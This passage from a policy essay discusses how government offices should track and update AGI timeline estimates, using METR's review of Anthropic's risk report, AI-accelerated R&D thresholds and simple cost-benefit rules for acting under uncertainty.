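Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic's redacted evidence adds to the public figures, but they did have earlier warnings. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In late September, the documentation for Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least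 1.5.

Mowshowitz therefore updated only slightly in November, and argued that anyone who needed a major update had made a mistake earlier. That criticism is fair as far as the published warnings go. But he also acknowledged that someone looking only at public models could have defended the view that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Unreleased models' scores made that view much harder to defend, and outsiders could not learn those scores from a launch.

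### A rule for a policy office

A policy office first needs to write down and date its estimate. The estimate should define AGI, give the probability of reaching it by a few fixed dates, such as the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2035, and list the results the office expects from the next models.

The office should then review the estimate on a schedule, perhaps every quarter. It can still respond quickly to unexpected evidence, as the AI Futures Project did. Lifland and colleagues barely changed their dates in a regular update in August 2026, then quickly published another after METR's report. In the November update, they calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as their *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for five months later.

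An early review needs thresholds that officials set in advance. Reasonable ones include:

- A new model falls outside the 90% range on two measures that use different kinds of task.
- Models from two different companies miss their forecasts in the same direction.
- An outside evaluator estimates that a leading company's progress has sped up by half or more.
- A new training method produces large gains in several subjects at a similar cost.

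Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of this kind. Cotra explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

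The dispute over the August report shows the weakness of a single cut-off. The estimate was just below two, with a wide margin of error, so the company could say it had not reached the threshold, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. A government can avoid much of this argument by starting its review at a lower figure, such as 1.5, because a review does not commit it to any further action.

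A review changes the estimate, but the costs of being wrong should decide what the office does about it. If a measure costs the same whether or not AGI arrives, and prevents a loss only if it does, the measure is worth taking when

chance of AGI in time > cost of the measure ÷ loss it prevents

These examples use invented numbers for AGI by 2030.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it prevents | Worth taking above |
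|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a small team of specialists | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Build up emergency capacity | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| Impose emergency limits on an industry | $50 billion | $100 billion | 50% |

An office that lowers its estimate from 35% to 25% after a disappointing launch should change none of these decisions. A rise from 35% to 55% changes only the last one. Officials can therefore work out before a launch how large an update would have to be to change a decision, and spend little time arguing about smaller ones.

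The same reasoning explains why people with quite different forecasts can agree on policy. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

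The plan also has to work if the estimate turns out to be wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if progress takes longer. Mowshowitz thought the updates after METR's report were in the right direction, but worried that some people had begun treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### When waiting takes too long

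Critics can object that this process is too slow. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by almost 60% in the 73 days that separated Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6, and more than triple in six months. A law that takes 18 months to pass would come into force after five doublings, when horizons are 32 times as long. The METR report came out more than a year after the start of the faster period it measured, which strengthens the objection.

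Officials can act before they are sure. After the first surprise in the earlier example, the chance of a faster rate is 29%. Suppose a $10 million programme is useful only if progress really is faster, and the next launch will settle the question. Waiting has a 71% chance of saving the $10 million, an expected saving of $7.1 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if the delay would do less than about $24 million of damage if progress is faster. An office should usually start cheap preparation at once and wait for confirmation before taking expensive steps that are hard to undo.

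Measures that take a long time to prepare require earlier decisions. If drafting a law takes a year, officials can begin after one strong surprise and decide whether to enact it once they have more evidence. This wastes some staff time if the alarm is false. Reacting fully to every launch would be far more wasteful, because a government that expanded its programmes after R1 and closed them after GPT-5 would have had to rebuild them a few months later.

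A government can review public models every week and still miss an acceleration among models that companies haven't released. To learn of it sooner, the government would need regular access to companies' internal measurements, or an outside evaluator with permission to tell officials what the public report leaves out.
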